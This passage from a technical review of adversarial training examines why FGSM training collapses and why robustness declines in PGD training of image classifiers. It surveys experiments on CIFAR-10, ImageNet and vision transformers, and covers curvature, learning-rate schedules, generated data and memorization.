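Huang and colleagues also used smaller steps for images with larger gradients. Training did not collapse, even though the average step was 10.8/255, longer than the fixed step of 8/255 used for comparison. Together, these experiments suggest that large-gradient images plausibly contribute to collapse. But such images are often harder to classify too, so choosing which images to train on does not show whether gradient length or difficulty is responsible.

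### Tiny gradient entries

Golgooni and colleagues focus instead on individual gradient entries that are close to zero. Huang and colleagues measured the gradient's overall length, so both can be right. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry. If an entry changes from 0.001 to −0.001, the perturbation of that colour value jumps from ε to −ε, even though the loss has hardly changed. Adversarial training tends to produce gradients with many entries near zero, so such jumps become more likely later in training.

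They support the claim with a derivation. The FGSM loss depends on the weights directly, and also indirectly through the perturbation η:

d/dW L(x + η, W) = ∂L/∂W + (∂η/∂W) · ∇ₓL(x + η)

Because η contains a sign function, ∂η/∂W is zero almost everywhere and infinite where a gradient entry crosses zero. At a minimum of the full FGSM objective, the ordinary weight gradient, ∂L/∂W, and the term containing ∂η/∂W must cancel. Golgooni and colleagues infer that ∂L/∂W can become huge near such a minimum. This inference is uncertain because training holds η fixed during the weight update and so does not search for a point where the two terms cancel.

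Their measurements show that large changes do occur. In a run with a random start and a step of twice the radius, the weights of three convolutional kernels changed sharply in the same epoch as the collapse, and the FGSM perturbations for a fixed batch changed much more between epochs. Because these changes coincided with the collapse, their timing does not show what caused it.

Golgooni and colleagues set the smallest 35 percent of gradient entries to zero before taking the sign. The perturbations then no longer changed abruptly, training did not collapse, and the resulting model had 47.6 percent accuracy under 50-step PGD. The step was still twice the radius, a size that had left the random-start model of Wong and colleagues with no robustness. When the loss is nearly linear, zeroing these entries weakens the attack only slightly, because small entries contribute little to the increase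 in loss.

Even so, the intervention changes more than the unstable signs. Because the affected colour values stay at their random starting points instead of moving to the limits, the average perturbation is about 12 percent shorter and more values remain inside the allowed range. Either effect might help. Leaving a random 35 percent of values in place would be a useful comparison.

Golgooni and colleagues concede that they have no reason to think every small gradient entry is fragile. Their second method keeps an entry only if its sign agrees at three random starting points, and it gave 47.9 percent. If an entry's sign varies within the radius, the gradients there are not fully aligned, so this version of the explanation is close to the one based on linearity.

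### Inducing a collapse by changing the data

The most direct evidence about cause comes from Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, who made training collapse at radii where it normally succeeds. They left the attack and the network alone and added a faint pattern to every image, with one pattern for each class:

x̃ = x + βv(y)

Here v(y) is the pattern for class y, and β is its strength. Each pattern contains only −1 and 1, so it changes every colour value by exactly β. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues built the patterns from low-frequency waves, which overlap strongly with the content of natural photographs. A linear classifier can tell the patterns apart, so they give the network an easy way to identify the class.

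They trained an 18-layer ResNet with FGSM at several radii and pattern strengths, using three seeds, and attacked the finished models with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts. At 4/255 and 6/255, FGSM training on the original CIFAR-10 does not collapse. With added patterns, the outcome depended on how β compared with ε:

- When β was much smaller than ε, robust accuracy was about the same as on the original images, and the network ignored the patterns.
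- When β was close to ε, training collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero.
- When β was much larger than ε, robust accuracy was high, because the patterns alone were enough for robust classification.

At 2/255 no collapse occurred, and at 8/255, where plain FGSM already fails, training collapsed for most values of β.

A linear example shows why intermediate strengths are special. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and the added pattern is βyu, where u has Euclidean length 1. Suppose also that the original image contributes at most γ in the direction of u, so that |uᵀx| ≤ γ. A classifier that looks only at this direction computes

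uᵀx̃ = uᵀx + βy

If β exceeds γ, this score has the correct sign on every clean image and is at least β − γ away from zero, so the classifier withstands any perturbation with a Euclidean length below β − γ. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.2, that limit is 0.6. To withstand perturbations of length 0.7, the classifier must also use the rest of the image. A pattern of intermediate strength is therefore enough for clean accuracy but not for robustness.

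### What the network learns before and after

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained networks with β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255 to find out which information they used. They tested the networks on three versions of the CIFAR-10 test set, with the correct patterns, with no patterns, and with patterns belonging to other classes. A network that relied only on the patterns would do well on the first version and badly on the others.

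Ordinary training produced such a network. PGD training produced one that used both sources. Its accuracy was better than chance on images without patterns and higher when the correct patterns were present. The FGSM network resembled the PGD network until about epoch 8. It then collapsed, and its accuracy on the original images fell as it came to rely on the patterns alone.

The network's curvature followed the same two stages. It increased steeply under both FGSM and PGD before epoch 8, then soon stabilized under PGD but ended 100 times higher under FGSM. Before the collapse, FGSM perturbations partly resembled the added patterns. Afterwards, the network depended more on those patterns, but the perturbations looked like noise, so FGSM was no longer targeting the features that mattered most.

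Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues propose that a network must become more nonlinear to combine the patterns with the image content, and that the added curvature eventually makes FGSM fail. The patterns are then enough to keep the training loss low, and the network loses the harder features.

To test whether this combination matters, they removed from each photograph any component that overlapped with the patterns, which corresponds to setting γ to zero in the linear example. Training then did not collapse at any combination of β and ε they tried, and curvature stayed low under both FGSM and PGD. This strongly suggests that the overlap matters, because the patterns alone did not cause a collapse. However, the removal also deletes some low-frequency content from the photographs, so it does not completely isolate the effect of the overlap.

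Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also probed the network's internal features by training simple classifiers to recognize the original CIFAR-10 images from the output of the second-last layer. With PGD training, the classifiers' accuracy rose along with curvature. With FGSM training, their accuracy rose at a similar rate until the collapse, then declined while curvature stayed high. This evidence is correlational, but it fits the proposed sequence.

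### From added patterns to natural images

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues reproduced the induced collapse on CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and two subsets of ImageNet. They also reproduced it with a larger network, with randomly chosen patterns, and with limits on the Euclidean length of the perturbation. On one of those subsets, ImageNet-100, PGD also failed to find adversarial examples after the collapse, and only AutoAttack exposed the lack of robustness. Strong curvature can therefore make multi-step attacks fail too.

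The evidence for natural images is less direct. Curvature on unmodified CIFAR-10 follows the same two stages, but this is only an observed similarity. An intervention that removed high-frequency detail from the photographs raised the robust accuracy of FGSM training at 8/255 from 0.0 to 47.0 percent. The robust accuracy of PGD training barely changed, from 50.6 to 49.7 percent.

At 16/255, robust accuracy remained at zero with the same filter. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that the features left in the filtered images are robust at the smaller radius but not at the larger one. Their own low-frequency patterns can also trigger a collapse, so high-frequency detail cannot be the only cause.

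These experiments show that features in the data can cause catastrophic overfitting. They do not identify which features cause it in ordinary photographs, or show that every collapse begins this way. Two remedies also support the proposed role of curvature. GradAlign and a method with stronger random noise both reduced curvature and prevented the induced collapse, although some pattern strengths required stronger settings.

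### Perturbations as backdoor triggers

In the patterned data, the network came to rely on a signal the researchers had added. More recently, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that the FGSM perturbation itself contains a similar signal. They compare it to the trigger in a backdoor attack, in which an attacker alters training data so that a particular pattern controls the model's prediction. FGSM uses the correct label to compute each perturbation, so the perturbation could carry information about that label.

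Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and compared the perturbation directions for different classes. The classes had clearly different distributions at epoch 5, before the collapse, but by epoch 20, after it, the distributions overlapped and the measured distance between them was zero. They infer that the collapsed network processes perturbations through a separate pathway from ordinary image content. The overlap is also a problem for their explanation, because a trigger that reveals the class should differ between classes. They answer that the trigger makes up only a small part of each perturbation.

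To test this, they added a penalty that pushes each perturbation direction away from the running average for its class. The penalty prevented collapse in all eight combinations of two training methods, two networks and two datasets. For random-start FGSM with the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, final accuracy under 50-step PGD was 21 percent with the penalty and 0 percent without it. This shows that changing the perturbations within a class can prevent collapse, but the penalty may work for reasons unrelated to a trigger.

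The accuracy figures give only mixed support to the idea that the perturbation carries information about the label. Zhao and colleagues found that collapsed models classified FGSM-perturbed training images about as well as clean ones, or better. On the CIFAR-100 test set, one collapsed model correctly classified 39.4 percent of clean images, 47.4 percent of FGSM-perturbed images, and 52.4 percent of images with only the random starting noise. Noise alone raised accuracy more than the full perturbation did, so familiarity with noise explains the improvement over clean images without any information about the label.

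Zhao and colleagues also found that collapsed networks contain outlier weights, whose magnitudes are far from their layer's average. Penalizing these weights kept training stable in all three runs. The penalty also helped when they trained on "unlearnable" images, which contain added class-specific perturbations that distract a network from the real content. It raised clean accuracy from 17.5 to 86.7 percent when the perturbations had a strength of 4/255, but accuracy reached only 46.6 percent at 8/255. Catastrophic overfitting and the failure to learn from these images thus appear to share some features, at least when the added perturbations are weak.

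Another result complicates the simple feedback explanation. One epoch of training on clean images could bring a model out of collapse, though Zhao and colleagues say that collapse tends to return. If FGSM images were equivalent to clean images after a collapse, this epoch should have made little difference. The two kinds of image must therefore still differ in ways that help maintain the collapse, as the trigger explanation would predict.

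### Drift that the training loss barely registers

In all the explanations so far, something drives the network toward a collapsed state. Pan proposes that the weights can instead drift there because the training loss does almost nothing to keep them away. If the loss is flat in some direction, its gradient there is close to zero, so random variation between batches can move the weights in that direction even if the network loses robustness as a result.

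Pan tested this with 12 pairs of saved models, taken every 100 batches around the collapse of a plain FGSM run. Each pair consisted of the current weights w and their running average w̄ at the same moment. Pan then evaluated intermediate models on the line between them:

w(t) = w̄ + t(w − w̄), for t from 0 to 1

Pan recomputed the FGSM perturbations for every intermediate model and measured the training loss, which varied by no more than 7.5 percent in either direction along each path. On the six paths from after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69 to 77 percent of its starting value, mostly beyond t = 0.6. The training loss was no lower at the collapsed end of the path than at the robust end.

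This finding and the jump in FGSM accuracy that Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli saw on the training set, which also appeared in Pan's own run, can both be true because they compare different models. The jump occurs between a network before the collapse and the same network afterwards, and would normally come with a noticeably lower training loss. Pan's path connects two sets of weights from the same moment, and the averaged weights may already have had a low loss.

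The percentage scale may also make the change look smaller than it is. Pan's protocol uses label smoothing of 0.4, which trains the network to assign some probability to the wrong classes. Under the usual definition with ten classes, the loss cannot fall below about 1.44. If the loss were 2.0, for example, a change of 7.5 percent would be 0.15, more than a quarter of the distance to that minimum. FGSM accuracy could change considerably with a loss change of that size.

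The path therefore shows that robust and collapsed weights can have similar training losses with no barrier between them, but not that the loss stayed flat as training moved from one to the other. Comparing the FGSM training loss of the last robust copy and the first collapsed copy of the current weights would address this directly.

There is also evidence that the drift in these runs is not purely random. Pan reports that the weights in plain FGSM training drift with a persistent bias, which eventually moves their running average too, so resetting the weights to that average does not rescue plain FGSM. This bias suggests that something in training favours the collapsed direction, as the feature-based explanation predicts. Random drift is more plausible for Pan's training method, where the average stayed robust, but the flat path comes from plain FGSM.

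The sharp weight change that Golgooni and colleagues observed is compatible with a nearly flat loss, because weights can move far without changing the loss much. Pan also found that the eight weight tensors that changed most, all in late convolutional layers, accounted for 58 percent of the squared change. But restoring the most-changed fifth of the tensors to their healthy values raised PGD-10 accuracy only from 4.3 to 13.3 percent, compared with 40.9 percent before the collapse. In that network, at least, the damage was too widespread to trace to a small set of abnormal weights.

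## How test robustness declines during multi-step training

PGD training rarely leads to catastrophic overfitting at the usual radius, but it is still prone to robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues showed this by training models well past their peak robust accuracy on the test set.

The result went against experience with ordinary training, where large networks can reach zero training error with no visible loss of test accuracy, so practitioners tend to train for as long as they can.

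### The CIFAR-10 learning curve

Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with a Wide ResNet-28-10, a 28-layer convolutional network with ten times as many channels per layer as the basic design. They trained it against PGD-10, with steps of 2/255 and a radius of 8/255, for 200 epochs in batches of 128 images. The learning rate, which scales the weight updates, started at 0.1 and dropped tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150.

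Robust test error reached its lowest value, 43.2 percent, shortly after the first learning rate cut. It then rose, averaging 51.4 percent over the last five epochs, while robust training error kept falling. The final model had trained for almost twice as long as the best checkpoint, but it misclassified about 820 more of the 10,000 test images under attack.

Clean test error fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9 to 13.4 percent, so clean accuracy did not reveal the decline. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines such a decline in ResNet-18 models by collecting the test images that the best checkpoint classified correctly under PGD-20 but the last checkpoint did not. Without a perturbation, the last checkpoint still classified more than 95 percent of these images correctly, so on most of them it had lost only its robustness to small perturbations.

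Because Rice and colleagues picked the best checkpoint by its test error, the low point could have been partly luck. To check this, they set aside 1,000 training images for a smaller network, a pre-activation ResNet-18, and chose the checkpoint that did best on those images. Its robust test error was 46.9 percent, compared with 46.7 percent for the checkpoint that did best on the test set, so luck explains very little of the decline. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also reports that robust test accuracy jumps after the learning rate is cut at epoch 100 and then falls.

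### Other datasets and ℓ2 attacks

Rice and colleagues repeated the experiment on three more datasets and with ℓ2 attacks, which limit the perturbation's Euclidean length. They used the pre-activation ResNet-18 for every setting except CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ attack and ImageNet, where they used a ResNet-50. The entries below are test errors in percent. The final errors are averages over the last five epochs, and "clean, best" is the clean error of the checkpoint with the lowest robust error.

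| Dataset and attack | Robust, best | Robust, final | Increase | Clean, best | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| SVHN, ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
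| CIFAR-100, ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 | 37.5 | 39.9 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 50.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 63.0 | 94.8 | 31.8 | 40.1 | 63.2 |

Robust error was higher at the end of training than at its lowest point in all eight settings. Clean error fell in five settings and rose in three, so clean accuracy often, but not always, remains stable during robust overfitting.

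The ImageNet increases are the largest in the table and the hardest to interpret. Rice and colleagues continued training publicly released robust models instead of training from scratch, and the resulting curves were noisy. In the ℓ∞ run, robust error had a standard deviation of 8.9 points over the last five epochs. Because the increase is measured from the lowest point of the curve, noise exaggerates it. But noise cannot explain all of the ℓ∞ increase, because the released model had a robust error of 66.4 percent before the extra training, 19 points below the final average. Rice and colleagues give three different values for the ℓ2 radius on ImageNet, so the table omits it.

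### The learning rate

Since the best checkpoint comes just after a sudden cut in the learning rate, the cut itself might seem to be at fault. Rice and colleagues tried four smoother schedules on CIFAR-10 with the pre-activation ResNet-18:

- a reduction of 0.01 every 50 epochs, over 500 epochs
- a straight-line fall from 0.1 to 0.01 between epochs 100 and 150
- a cosine curve from 0.1 to zero over 200 epochs
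- a rise from zero to 0.2 followed by a fall back to zero, also over 200 epochs

The smoother learning rate schedules gave smoother test curves, but robust error still rose eventually, and none of them matched the best checkpoint from the schedule with a sudden cut. The rise-and-fall schedule reached its best checkpoint near the end of training. When Rice and colleagues extended it to 300 epochs, both the best and final checkpoints were worse.

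Suddenly cutting the learning rate at epoch 60, 70, 80 or 90 instead of 100 gave best errors between 46.9 and 47.4 percent, close to the usual 46.7. A deeper cut, to 0.006 instead of 0.01, lowered the best error to 46.0 percent, while a cut to only 0.05 gave 49.3. Robust overfitting still occurred with the tuned schedules. A large drop in the learning rate thus improves test robustness briefly, but further training at the lower rate reverses the improvement.

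On SVHN, robust test error began to rise before any learning rate cut, after only nine epochs in the ℓ2 run. Training started at a learning rate of 0.01, the rate that CIFAR-10 training reaches after its first cut. Rice and colleagues suggest that robust overfitting begins once the learning rate is below some threshold, and that the SVHN runs started below it. The ℓ2 run on ImageNet is consistent with a different threshold, since its robustness changed little until they lowered the rate to 0.001.

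A later experiment suggests that the number of passes over the data matters too. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for either 400 or 800 epochs, with a smooth schedule spread over the whole run. Robust accuracy on held-out images peaked at epoch 86 in the shorter run and epoch 88 in the longer one, even though the shorter run was by then about a fifth of the way through its schedule and the longer one only about a tenth.

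### Wider networks

Adding parameters and training for longer both let a network fit its training data more closely. In ordinary training, neither usually causes a lasting rise in test error. As networks grow, test error can fall, rise, and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. Researchers often cite this pattern to explain why very large networks generalize well.

Rice and colleagues trained Wide ResNets of different widths on CIFAR-10 to test whether double descent also applies to robust error. They found that it did, as the final models' robust test error fell again when the width factor increased beyond 5. But at every width, the final model was clearly worse than the best checkpoint from the same run.

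| Width factor | Best robust error (%) | Final robust error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| 20 | 41.8 | 48.8 |

Doubling the width improved robustness both at the best checkpoint and at the end of training, so the decline is no reason to prefer a small network. But the wider network at the end of training was 5.6 points worse than the narrower one at its best, so the choice of checkpoint mattered more than network size in this comparison.

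Double descent cannot explain robust overfitting, because it describes how error changes with network size, whereas robust overfitting occurs within a single training run. Nor does it offer a way to prevent robust overfitting, since the largest network that Rice and colleagues could fit on their hardware still showed it.

### How TRADES lost its advantage

If robustness depends so much on when training stops, a comparison between two methods can mislead when one stops at its peak and the other does not. Rice and colleagues found this problem with TRADES, a training objective from 2019 that many researchers regarded as a substantial improvement on PGD training. In its usual form, TRADES minimizes

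L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL(p(x), p(x + δ))

Here p(x) is the network's set of class probabilities for x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term is the loss on the clean image. The second penalizes any change that the attack causes in the prediction, and β sets the balance between the two terms.

The TRADES paper reported a robust test error of 43.4 percent on CIFAR-10. Its schedule lasted 100 epochs, with the first learning-rate cut at epoch 75, but the released code stopped after 76 epochs. When Rice and colleagues reproduced the run, the checkpoint just after that cut was the best of all 100 epochs, so the reported model had in effect been stopped early. Rice and colleagues then trained TRADES to convergence on the 200-epoch schedule and compared it with PGD training, using their own PGD attack for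 both.

| Training method | Best robust error (%) | Final robust error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| TRADES | 45.0 | 50.6 |

TRADES leads PGD by 6.4 points when TRADES is taken at its best and PGD at the end of training. PGD leads by 1.8 points when both are taken at their best, and TRADES leads by 0.8 when both are taken at the end. PGD at its best also did better under the attack from the TRADES code, with an error of 42.3 percent. These differences are too small to prove that PGD is better, but they show that most of TRADES's apparent advantage came from the stopping point. Rice and colleagues conclude that early stopping alone could match nearly all the gains newer training methods had reported by then.

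TRADES also provided an exception to the decline. The pre-activation ResNet-18 lost no test robustness on the 100-epoch schedule, but the other three combinations of network and schedule did lose some. Rice and colleagues attribute the exception to the short schedule and the smaller network. A run without a decline may have ended before one could develop.

### The perturbation radius

The decline is also milder when the training attack is weaker. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* shows this on CIFAR-10 for radii from 2/255 to 8/255. This fits the contrast with ordinary training, which is the same as adversarial training at a radius of zero.

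The ℓ2 results of Rice and colleagues support the same conclusion, but less clearly. Their ℓ2 attack was easier to withstand than their ℓ∞ attack on each of the three smaller datasets. On SVHN, robust error increased by 1.2 points under the ℓ2 attack and 6.6 under the ℓ∞ attack, but on CIFAR-100 the increases were similar, at 5.7 and 6.7 points. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, which may be why robustness declined markedly even under the easier attack.

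### Larger training sets

Wang and colleagues measured how the decline changes as the training set grows. They added images from a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step and had learned only from the CIFAR-10 training set. They trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 for 400 epochs at a radius of 8/255 with different numbers of generated images, and tested with 40-step PGD.

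| Generated images | Best epoch | Best robust accuracy (%) | Final robust accuracy (%) | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 55.7 | 46.5 | 9.2 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 57.0 | 50.0 | 6.9 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 59.9 | 55.0 | 4.9 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 61.7 | 60.3 | 1.4 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 63.9 | 63.7 | 0.2 |
| 1 million | 394 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 0.2 |

As the training set grew, test robustness peaked later and declined less afterward. With 500,000 generated images, the decline almost disappeared. AutoAttack gave nearly the same results, with a decline of 9.1 points without generated images and none with 500,000.

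Each epoch took the same time regardless of how many generated images were available, so the network saw each image less often when the collection was larger. With 500,000 generated images, each one appeared about 30 times in 400 epochs, whereas each original image appeared 400 times when no generated images were used.

Generated images also changed the effect of longer training. With 20 million of them, the final model's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 63.8 percent after 400 epochs to 67.3 percent after 2,400. Without them, it was 44.9 percent after 400 epochs and 44.6 percent after 800, and the best checkpoint from the 800-epoch run was also slightly worse.

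In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues generated enough CIFAR-10 images to train the models behind their scaling laws without repeating any image. Those models therefore could not overfit through repetition.

Robust overfitting remains a problem where data are limited. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes it as a known weakness of adversarial training and calls diffusion-generated data arguably the most effective remedy so far.

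### Vision transformers

Most of these measurements come from convolutional networks. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and use attention to combine information from them. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained transformers on CIFAR-10 with 50 million generated images. They used the last checkpoint of every run, without early stopping. With this much data, transformers too benefited from longer training. ViT-B/2 reached 71.3 percent accuracy under AutoAttack after 2,000 epochs and 72.5 percent after 6,000. The larger ViT-L/2 reached 72.2 percent after 2,000 epochs and 75.0 percent after 10,000.

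The evidence on transformers with small training sets is less consistent. *SAFER* (Gopal, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes them as particularly prone to overfitting in adversarial training because of their many parameters and complex structure. It improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet by retraining only the layers judged most likely to overfit. But its main comparison is between training methods, and a better result from one method does not show that robustness had peaked and declined under another. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) found no need for more epochs to improve robustness, which could reflect a plateau as easily as a decline.

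Wu and colleagues also trained ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs on the original CIFAR-10 images alone. Its final accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.9 percent, about ten points higher than the Wide ResNet that Wang and colleagues trained for 400 epochs without generated images. The two recipes differ in several ways, and the transformer could still have suffered robust overfitting if its robust accuracy peaked earlier in the run.

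A mathematical analysis suggests that a transformer can fit its training data almost perfectly without losing robustness on new data. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, studied a simplified transformer on artificial images in which one patch contains a class signal μ and the others contain random noise. They proved that, under certain conditions, robust training loss comes close to zero while robust test error stays below

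exp(−C · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/‖μ‖)²)

In this bound, C is a constant, d is the number of values in a patch, SNR is the strength of the signal relative to the noise, and τ is the perturbation radius for each patch. If C · d · SNR² is 20, the bound is below 0.001 percent when the radius is a fifth of the signal's length, and 45 percent when it is four fifths. The guarantee weakens as the radius grows, in line with the larger declines at larger radii on CIFAR-10. However, the bound is only an upper limit on the error at the end of training, so it does not predict whether or when test robustness would start to fall.

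Large comparisons of finished models cannot settle this either. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 229 models, including convolutional networks and transformers, on seven datasets. It found that adversarial training tends to widen the gap between training and test performance, but a wider gap alone does not show that test performance declined.

More data clearly helps modern networks on ImageNet. Huang, Chen and Lin started from strong pretrained models and trained them for 100 epochs at a radius of 4/255. Adding 4 million generated images raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.4 to 54.3 percent for a modern convolutional network and from 51.6 to 54.9 percent for a transformer. Because these are final scores, we cannot tell from them whether either network had been more robust earlier in training. The direct evidence of a decline on ImageNet is still the two noisy continued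 runs from 2020.

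## Why more multi-step training lowers test robustness

Robust overfitting leaves a network with a large robust generalization gap and less test robustness than it had earlier in training. These two effects need separate explanations. A shortage of training images can explain a large gap, but it cannot by itself explain why test robustness peaks and then falls, because the number of images is the same at every epoch.

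In most explanations, test robustness falls because the network fits its perturbed training images too closely. Researchers disagree about which images are responsible and what triggers the overfitting.

### Robust learning needs more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, by Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, proves that robust classification can require far more training examples than ordinary classification. The proof uses artificial data with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. Each example is a point in d dimensions, drawn from a Gaussian distribution around its class centre:

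x ~ N(yθ*, σ²I)

The vector θ* has length √d, so its entries typically have magnitude about 1. The noise σ in each entry can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). A single entry then gives little information about the class, but all the entries together are enough to identify it.

For ordinary classification, one training example is enough, because a linear classifier with weights w = yx misclassifies at most 1 percent of new examples, with high probability. For robust classification at a fixed radius ε of up to 1/4, averaging yx over n examples works if n is at least a constant times ε²√d. If n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, no learning algorithm does appreciably better than guessing.

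A rough calculation shows where ε²√d comes from. Let w be the average of yx over n training examples. On a new example, the score for the correct class is about d, and an attack lowers it by ε times the ℓ1 norm of w. Each entry of w contains noise of about σ/√n, so when noise dominates, the attack removes about εdσ/√n. This is less than d only if n exceeds ε²σ², which equals ε²√d when σ = d^(1/4). The attack makes the errors in the entries of w all add up, whereas they would otherwise mostly cancel.

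For CIFAR-10's 3,072 input values, √d is about 55, but the theorem does not specify the constants, so this figure cannot be used to predict how many images would be needed. The number of examples needed also depends on the type of data. In a second model, every input value is 1 or −1, and noise flips some of the values. Rounding each value to 1 or −1 undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. Schmidt and colleagues found that a similar thresholding layer reduced the number of images needed on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

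These rates depend on the number of examples, the dimension and the radius, but not on the number of training steps. The lower limit applies to every learning algorithm, including one that stops early, so it is the same at epoch 100 and epoch 200. The limit would also be consistent with a run in which test robustness rose to a plateau and stayed there.

*Does Order Matter* derives a lower limit on the gap that does change during training. It applies when the labels contain noise of variance v and the loss is the squared error:

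gap ≥ v − (√r + Lρ)²

Here r is the error on clean training images, ρ is the perturbation radius, and L limits how fast the model's output can change with its input. If v = 0.25 and Lρ = 0.1, lowering r from 0.09 to 0.01 raises the minimum gap from 0.09 to 0.21. All of this increase comes from the lower training error. The proof uses only the fact that test error is never below v, so it predicts a wider gap but not a loss of test robustness. This lower bound on the gap could apply to a deep network with bounded outputs, but it is useful only when Lρ is small, and L is hard to compute for such networks.

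### Memorizing the labels of hard images

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) attributes the decline to the labels. Training normally uses one-hot labels, which give the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. For an image near a decision boundary, some perturbed versions may not justify such certainty, even if the original label is correct, so Dong and colleagues regard these labels as noisy. They propose that the network fits the easier images first and later memorizes the hard ones, which lowers its robustness on new images.

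Researchers tested whether a network can memorize perturbed images by training on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. A Wide ResNet-28-10 trained with TRADES reached nearly 100 percent robust training accuracy. PGD training converged only when it began with clean images and gradually shifted to perturbed ones. Networks can therefore memorize perturbed images, but this does not show that they rely on memorization when the labels are correct.

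Two observations support the proposal. Test robustness did not decline at small radii, where one-hot labels are more appropriate. Also, mostly the same images were hard for two networks trained with different seeds. The Kendall rank correlation between their losses was 0.85, so about 92 percent of image pairs had the same order in both networks. Difficulty thus depends mainly on the image, but neither observation shows that fitting hard images causes the decline.

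Dong and colleagues then changed the training targets using temporal ensembling, which keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each training image and penalizes the network for departing from it. With ordinary PGD training of a ResNet-18, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from a best of 52.6 percent to 44.9 percent at the end of training. With temporal ensembling, it fell only from 55.8 to 54.8 percent.

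Label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount, still left a decline of 4.8 points. This fits the proposal if hard images need softer labels than easy ones. But temporal ensembling also keeps the network's predictions close to its earlier ones, so it would slow any harmful change late in training, whatever the cause.

### Removing images according to their loss

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, attribute the decline in test robustness to training images that the network already fits well. They compared CIFAR-10 runs at radii from 0 to 10/255. Test robustness did not decline at small radii, where most training images had a small loss. It did decline at larger radii, where many images had a small loss and many others had a large one, so either group could have been responsible.

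Yu and colleagues tested whether large-loss or small-loss images cause the decline by removing each group from training at 8/255. When they removed large-loss images at about epoch 100, just before the decline normally begins, test robustness still fell significantly. When they removed small-loss images from the start, it did not fall. Most of the harm came from images whose loss became small only after the learning rate was cut. Yu and colleagues suggest that the attack becomes too weak for these images as the network grows more robust, and that further training on them lowers test robustness.

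This experiment changes what the network learns from, rather than only measuring a correlation. But leaving out every image whose loss is below a threshold also limits how closely the network can fit any image, much like early stopping applied to each image separately. The result would be the same if fitting any image too closely were harmful, regardless of how weak the attack on it was. The two removals also started at different times, which makes them harder to compare.

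The result is difficult to reconcile with label memorization. If hard images with noisy labels caused the decline, removing images with a large loss should have reduced it. The two groups may partly describe the same images at different times, because an image that is hard at epoch 100 has a small loss once the network has memorized it. That would explain the harm from images whose loss fell late, but not why the decline persisted without the hard images.

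Dong and colleagues got a different result with co-teaching, in which two networks select training images for each other to filter out noisy labels. In its standard form, co-teaching keeps the images with the lowest loss, so it resembles the removal that did not help Yu and colleagues. Yet it reduced the decline in accuracy under PGD-10 from 7.7 to 0.8 points, although the best accuracy was 1.4 points lower. The two experiments do not directly contradict each other, because co-teaching uses two networks and selects images throughout training, but they leave the role of hard images unclear.

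### Sharper minima in weight space

Another explanation concerns sharp minima, where small changes to the network's weights raise the loss a lot. The loss on new images is a slightly different function of the weights than the training loss, so its minimum may be at slightly different weights. If the minimum is sharp, even this small shift can make the test loss much higher at the weights that minimize the training loss.

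*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) measures the sharpness of the loss surface by moving the weights in random directions and recomputing the PGD perturbations at each point. Earlier attempts reused the perturbations computed for the original weights, which underestimates the loss at other weights. In one run with a pre-activation ResNet-18, test robustness peaked at epoch 103. The loss surface was flat before the peak and grew sharper afterwards, as the generalization gap widened. The same pattern appeared with other networks, datasets and learning-rate schedules.

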